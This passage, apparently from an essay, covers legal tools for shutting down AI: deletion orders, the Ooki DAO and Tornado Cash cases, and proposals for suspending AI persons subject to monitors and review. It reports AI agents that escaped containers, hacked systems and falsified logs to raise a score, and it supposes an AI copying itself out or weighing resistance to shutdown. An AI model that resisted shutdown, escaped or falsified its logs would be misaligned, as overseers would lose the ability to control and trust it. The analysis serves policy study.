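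The Rite Aid order of December 2023 is more relevant to harmful AI, because the main complaint was about how the system behaved. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers, especially in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside firms to do the same. Its shops stayed open, and the order did not stop its suppliers from selling other face-recognition systems to other retailers.

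*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, reports that other enforcers and litigants have taken up model deletion and sought it in a wider range of cases. The FTC itself may be losing interest. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He said that all options were still available but that a remedy has to solve the problem, Law360 reports.

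All of these orders depended on a company that could obey them. Abbott and Sarch mention decentralised, supposedly "unstoppable" programs, and two American cases have tested what courts can do about them. Both cases involved smart contracts, not AI. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared database kept by many computers at once.

Ooki DAO was an online group whose members voted on how to run a trading platform. The platform's founders handed it over to the group in 2021, and one of them told members that the founders could then do nothing if regulators asked them to comply. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the group for offering illegal trading and served the papers through the help chat on its website. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 a federal judge in California held that the group was a "person" that the regulator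 could sue, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The founders had already paid $250,000 to settle. But the platform ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Taking down the website did not remove them, so people with the right software could still reach them.

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, was even harder to control. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main smart contracts, so that nobody could alter or remove them. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covered property, and the court held that code which nobody can alter, control or keep others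 from using is not property. The judges noted that the contracts had remained available to anyone with an internet connection despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

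A large AI model is easier to stop than Tornado Cash in one respect. Blockchains are far too slow to run it, so it needs ordinary servers, and a court can give orders to their owners. Its money could be harder to reach. An agent that kept its savings in a contract like Tornado Cash's could still pay for servers after a receiver had emptied its company's bank account, if a provider would accept the payment.

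## The view that an AI with rights of its own needs a different model

Some philosophers and lawyers think that shutting down an AI could one day wrong the AI itself. The views described so far assume that it could wrong only the AI's owner, customers or creditors. If a future AI system were a person in its own right, it would be owed something under the law, and dissolving a company would be a poor precedent for shutting it down.

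Alexander and Simon write mainly about AIs with rights of their own, and treat AI-run companies as the easy case. They say that no current system qualifies as a natural person, and they don't recommend building one that would. They write that a ban on such systems may well be plan A, and that their paper is plan B.

### Persons the law creates and persons it recognises

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, use the distinction between corporate and natural persons to explain why a state can dissolve a company but not a human: "What the law brings into being by decree, it can take away." A birth certificate only records that a person exists, so cancelling it would not make the child any less of a person. They also argue that "natural" here is the opposite of "conventional" rather than "manufactured", so a factory-made machine could in principle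 be a natural person.

Under modern human rights law, a natural person has some rights that no state may revoke. Older law let states revoke them through outlawry and through "civil death", a punishment that could remove even the right to life. If an AI were a natural person under modern law, the state could not make it a "digital outlaw" of the kind Leibo and colleagues describe.

In their 2025 paper, Alexander and colleagues argue from legal coherence and do not assume that AI systems can suffer. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, but an object cannot marry or inherit. They think the law can keep treating today's systems as objects, and they tentatively favour natural personhood for a small class of future, humanlike systems. They reject any status in between, citing slavery, under which the law treated people as persons for some purposes and as property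 for others.

Others dispute this choice of categories. Leshem (2026), in *Laws Shifting Circles*, finds centuries of precedent for a middle status and proposes it for AI systems that cannot feel. These "epipersons" would have dignity interests that courts could enforce, but not the full rights of humans. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) reserves the word "people" for humans and treats other persons as artificial creations. If that is right, any personhood an AI had would be granted by the state, and the corporate precedent would still fit.

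Alexander and Simon suggest six possible criteria for natural personhood:

- reasoning
- autonomy
- an identity that persists over time
- sentience or consciousness
- a robust inclination to act morally
- the ability to make and keep promises

They leave the final list to lawmakers. Persistent identity is especially hard to establish for chatbots, because one model runs as a huge number of short-lived copies and it isn't obvious which of them would be the person. It would be easier to establish for a robot whose memory and hardware no other system shares.

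Incorporating an AI would not give it this kind of protection. In the draft book *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that some possible artificial systems would deserve humanlike rights. Alexander and Simon quote a line from the draft that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". An A-corp's rights would belong to the company, not to the AI that ran it, so the human owners could still wipe that AI and install another while the company kept its rights.

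### What suspension takes away and what deletion takes away

The right that matters most for shutdown is continuity of existence, which Alexander and Simon adopt as a working hypothesis. It would protect an AI person from permanent deletion and entitle it to keep its stored state and a single, unified identity. They compare it to the human right to life.

Suspension does not breach this right as they define it, because the weights and state survive. It restricts liberty, as the law already does for people in quarantine, prison and psychiatric hospitals. They think suspension is milder than detention because a suspended AI experiences nothing and can resume where it stopped, while a prisoner lives through the sentence and grows older.

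I think they overstate this by adding that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. An AI that spent five years in storage would come back to expired contracts and newer competitors, and a friend might have died. The law can treat a restored company as if it had never left the register, but restoring the AI wouldn't give it back the time it missed with other people. Suspension is still far less harmful than deletion, though the harm grows with time.

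Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion stored numbers, or weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars a year to keep with a commercial provider. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Alexander and Simon cite this as proof that storage need not be prohibitively expensive.

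The commitment covers less than continuity of existence would require. It preserves weights, but an agent that has worked for years also has memories and unfinished plans, which may be all that distinguishes it from another agent with the same weights. It is also a company's own policy, tied to the company's lifetime. If Anthropic were wound up, a receiver would have to decide what to do with the weights, and creditors might want them sold.

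Continuity of existence would also change the remedies regulators use now. If the Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete a model that was a natural person, the order would put the model to death for its developer's offence. A court would probably have to order the model sealed instead.

### Quarantine, review and trial

Alexander and Simon model their procedure on quarantine and civil commitment, the process by which a state confines someone whose mental illness makes them dangerous. A specialised AI that is not itself a person would monitor AI persons for signs of danger. For this role they suggest Scientist AI, a system proposed by Bengio's organisation LawZero that would be good at solving problems but have few goals of its own. AI persons would also have to report themselves if they noticed that they were developing dangerous goals. If the agreed warning signs appeared,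 the monitor would immediately suspend the AI person.

A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case. The suspended AI can't speak for itself, so a human or AI representative it chose in advance appears for it. The government keeps a register of these representatives, and the board appoints one if the AI hasn't chosen one. The representative can see the evidence and appeal. The board either restarts the AI or keeps it suspended, and it may order retraining in place of the psychiatric treatment that courts impose on people. Schwitzgebel's draft calls such retraining "brainwashing", and the proposal accepts that it needs close scrutiny.

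A long suspension would come up for review at fixed intervals. Alexander and Simon suggest that the government should have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no new alignment technique could fix the problem without damaging the AI's autonomy. They also see precedents for making the government pay for research into such fixes.

If the AI has already done serious harm, a trial with a higher standard of proof follows the suspension. A court could order deletion only after that trial, under the same rules as a death sentence. Most of Europe has abolished the death penalty in all circumstances, so courts there presumably couldn't order deletion.

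American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the Constitution requires. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings. It ruled for the government, partly because Eldridge could have a full hearing later and recover any money wrongly withheld.

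Suppose an AI person manages drug supplies for a group of hospitals, and the monitor reports that it is trying to copy itself to an outside server. The AI has a real but modest interest in avoiding a three-day suspension and the strongest possible interest in avoiding deletion.

The risk of a mistake depends on how rare dangerous systems are. Suppose there are 10,000 AI persons, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 of its 109 alerts, or roughly 92%, will be false, so a hearing at which someone checks the logs would be very valuable.

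The government's interest is in stopping the copying before it succeeds, which it can't do if it has to wait for a hearing. So the test supports suspending the AI at once and holding the hearing within days, but not deleting the AI based on the alert. Even a longer suspension would need far more evidence than an alert that is right about 8% of the time, since the Supreme Court held in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that civil commitment requires "clear and convincing" proof.

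### When the court gets it wrong

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the best-known example of a company that received a penalty nobody could undo. Its staff had shredded documents about Enron, the failed energy company it audited, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Regulators bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. Many clients had already left after the indictment in March.

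In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The ruling left open whether the firm was guilty, and prosecutors never retried the case. By the time of the ruling, the firm had shrunk from about 85,000 employees worldwide to roughly 200, though no court had ordered its dissolution.

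Andersen's collapse persuaded many people that a conviction is itself a corporate death penalty. Gabriel Markoff tested this in a 2013 law article. He examined 54 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. This suggests that convictions don't generally destroy companies, but prosecutors may have settled with the companies most likely to collapse, which would keep them out of the sample. Andersen would not have been in it either, because it was a private partnership.

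Andersen was fragile because it needed official permission to do its main work and clients who trusted its signature. An AI agent on a register that every bank checks would be in much the same position, so I expect it would fare more like Andersen than like Markoff's companies. If a court cleared the AI three years later, someone could use its stored weights and state to restart it exactly as it was, which nobody could do for Andersen, but the AI's customers would probably still be gone.

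### Whether rights would block shutdown

Bengio told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon also cite a panel at Davos in January 2026, where Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea of granting robots rights and then building superintelligence. Tegmark has since coordinated a declaration calling for a ban on AI personhood, and several US states have passed or proposed laws denying it.

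Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is more worried about what AI systems will come to believe. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) objects that Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that says their moral status is uncertain. When Claude expresses uncertainty about its status, people take this as evidence, although the training produced it. Suleyman thinks that controlling a superhuman system that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

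The essay illustrates the danger with an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise a benchmark score, broke out of their containers, hacked outside systems and falsified their logs. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. That belief might well make things worse, but by this account the agents did all this just to raise a score, so training AI systems to think they have no rights would not be enough to keep them under control.

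In a column published by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Suleyman also warned that if AI systems convince people that they have a right not to be switched off, "their human advocates will lobby for their protection".

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects robot personhood for a different reason. In the provocatively titled 2010 chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson argues that people remain responsible for what robots do because people own them and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. Bryson also argues that treating robots as persons dehumanises real people and encourages bad decisions about who is to blame. On this view, designers should not build robots to which anyone would owe anything.

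Alexander and Simon answer that having rights has never made a person immune from confinement. States routinely detain dangerous people, and humans would keep the right to life and security, which governments must protect. Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, likewise thinks an AI that really had feelings would be entitled to freedom from cruelty, while humans would keep the right of self-defence. Bengio's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about law, because rights would put conditions on shutdown without forbidding it.

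They also argue that rights could make shutdown easier, because an AI has less reason to resist a suspension that it expects to end. Suppose an AI values its future at 100 and has a 30% chance of escaping if it resists, but will be deleted if it fails. If shutdown always means deletion, compliance is worth 0 and resistance 30, so it resists. If shutdown means storage with a 60% chance of a restart, compliance is worth 60, so it cooperates (ignoring the time it loses in storage). But this only works if the AI believes the promise. If it thinks the chance of a restart is below 30%, it will still resist.

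There is some reason to doubt that a suspended AI would ever be restarted. In the 1990s Minnesota began confining sex offenders in a treatment programme after they had served their sentences, on the ground that they were still dangerous. In 2015 a federal judge found that the programme had never fully released anyone and ruled it unconstitutional, though an appeals court later reversed that ruling. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension which becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. They propose regular reviews in which the government bears the burden of proof. This is an improvement on Minnesota's system, which left many people to petition for their own release. Still, officials would have an incentive to leave even harmless AIs in storage, because they will be blamed for whatever a dangerous AI does after they restart it and are unlikely to be blamed for keeping a harmless one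 suspended.

Predicting danger is contested even for human detainees. Alexander and Simon call it perhaps the most controversial part of their scheme, and point to precedents such as no-fly lists, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and a Chicago police list, since abandoned, of people likely to be involved in violence. These precedents show that governments have used predictions, but not that the predictions were good or the process fair.

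Emergencies are easier to handle with one AI than with many. Suspending an AI first and reviewing the suspension later covers the first few minutes of an emergency, provided that the monitor can reach the machine. But if each of the 1,200 agents in Suleyman's example were a person, the state would have to hold 1,200 reviews, and an AI that could copy itself could create new cases faster than any board could review them.

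There could also be a dispute over the AI's legal status before any of this began. Alexander and Simon say that systems which nobody can align would probably not qualify as persons, so the state could switch them off without a legal barrier. That leaves the most dangerous systems with the least protection, which may be sensible, but it gives every system facing shutdown a reason to claim to be a person. A court would then have to decide whether the AI had rights before it knew which procedure applied. Lawmakers could avoid this delay by allowing immediate suspension in every case, with the AI's status settled afterwards.

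Partial rights would not remove the difficulty. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers an AI with a 15% chance of being a person and rejects giving it 15% of a person's rights, partly because even these would "hobble" shutdown and testing. He thinks "patchy rights" would work better. The AI might have full protection against murder but no vote, and officials could pause or modify it far more readily than they could detain a human, as long as they followed a formal process. He concedes that this would still oppress any AI that was a person and leave humans at serious risk.

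He would prefer not to create such systems unless it is truly necessary. Suleyman largely agrees. In November 2026 he said that he would reconsider his position if evidence of AI consciousness emerged, but that building conscious AI would be "reckless" (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*).
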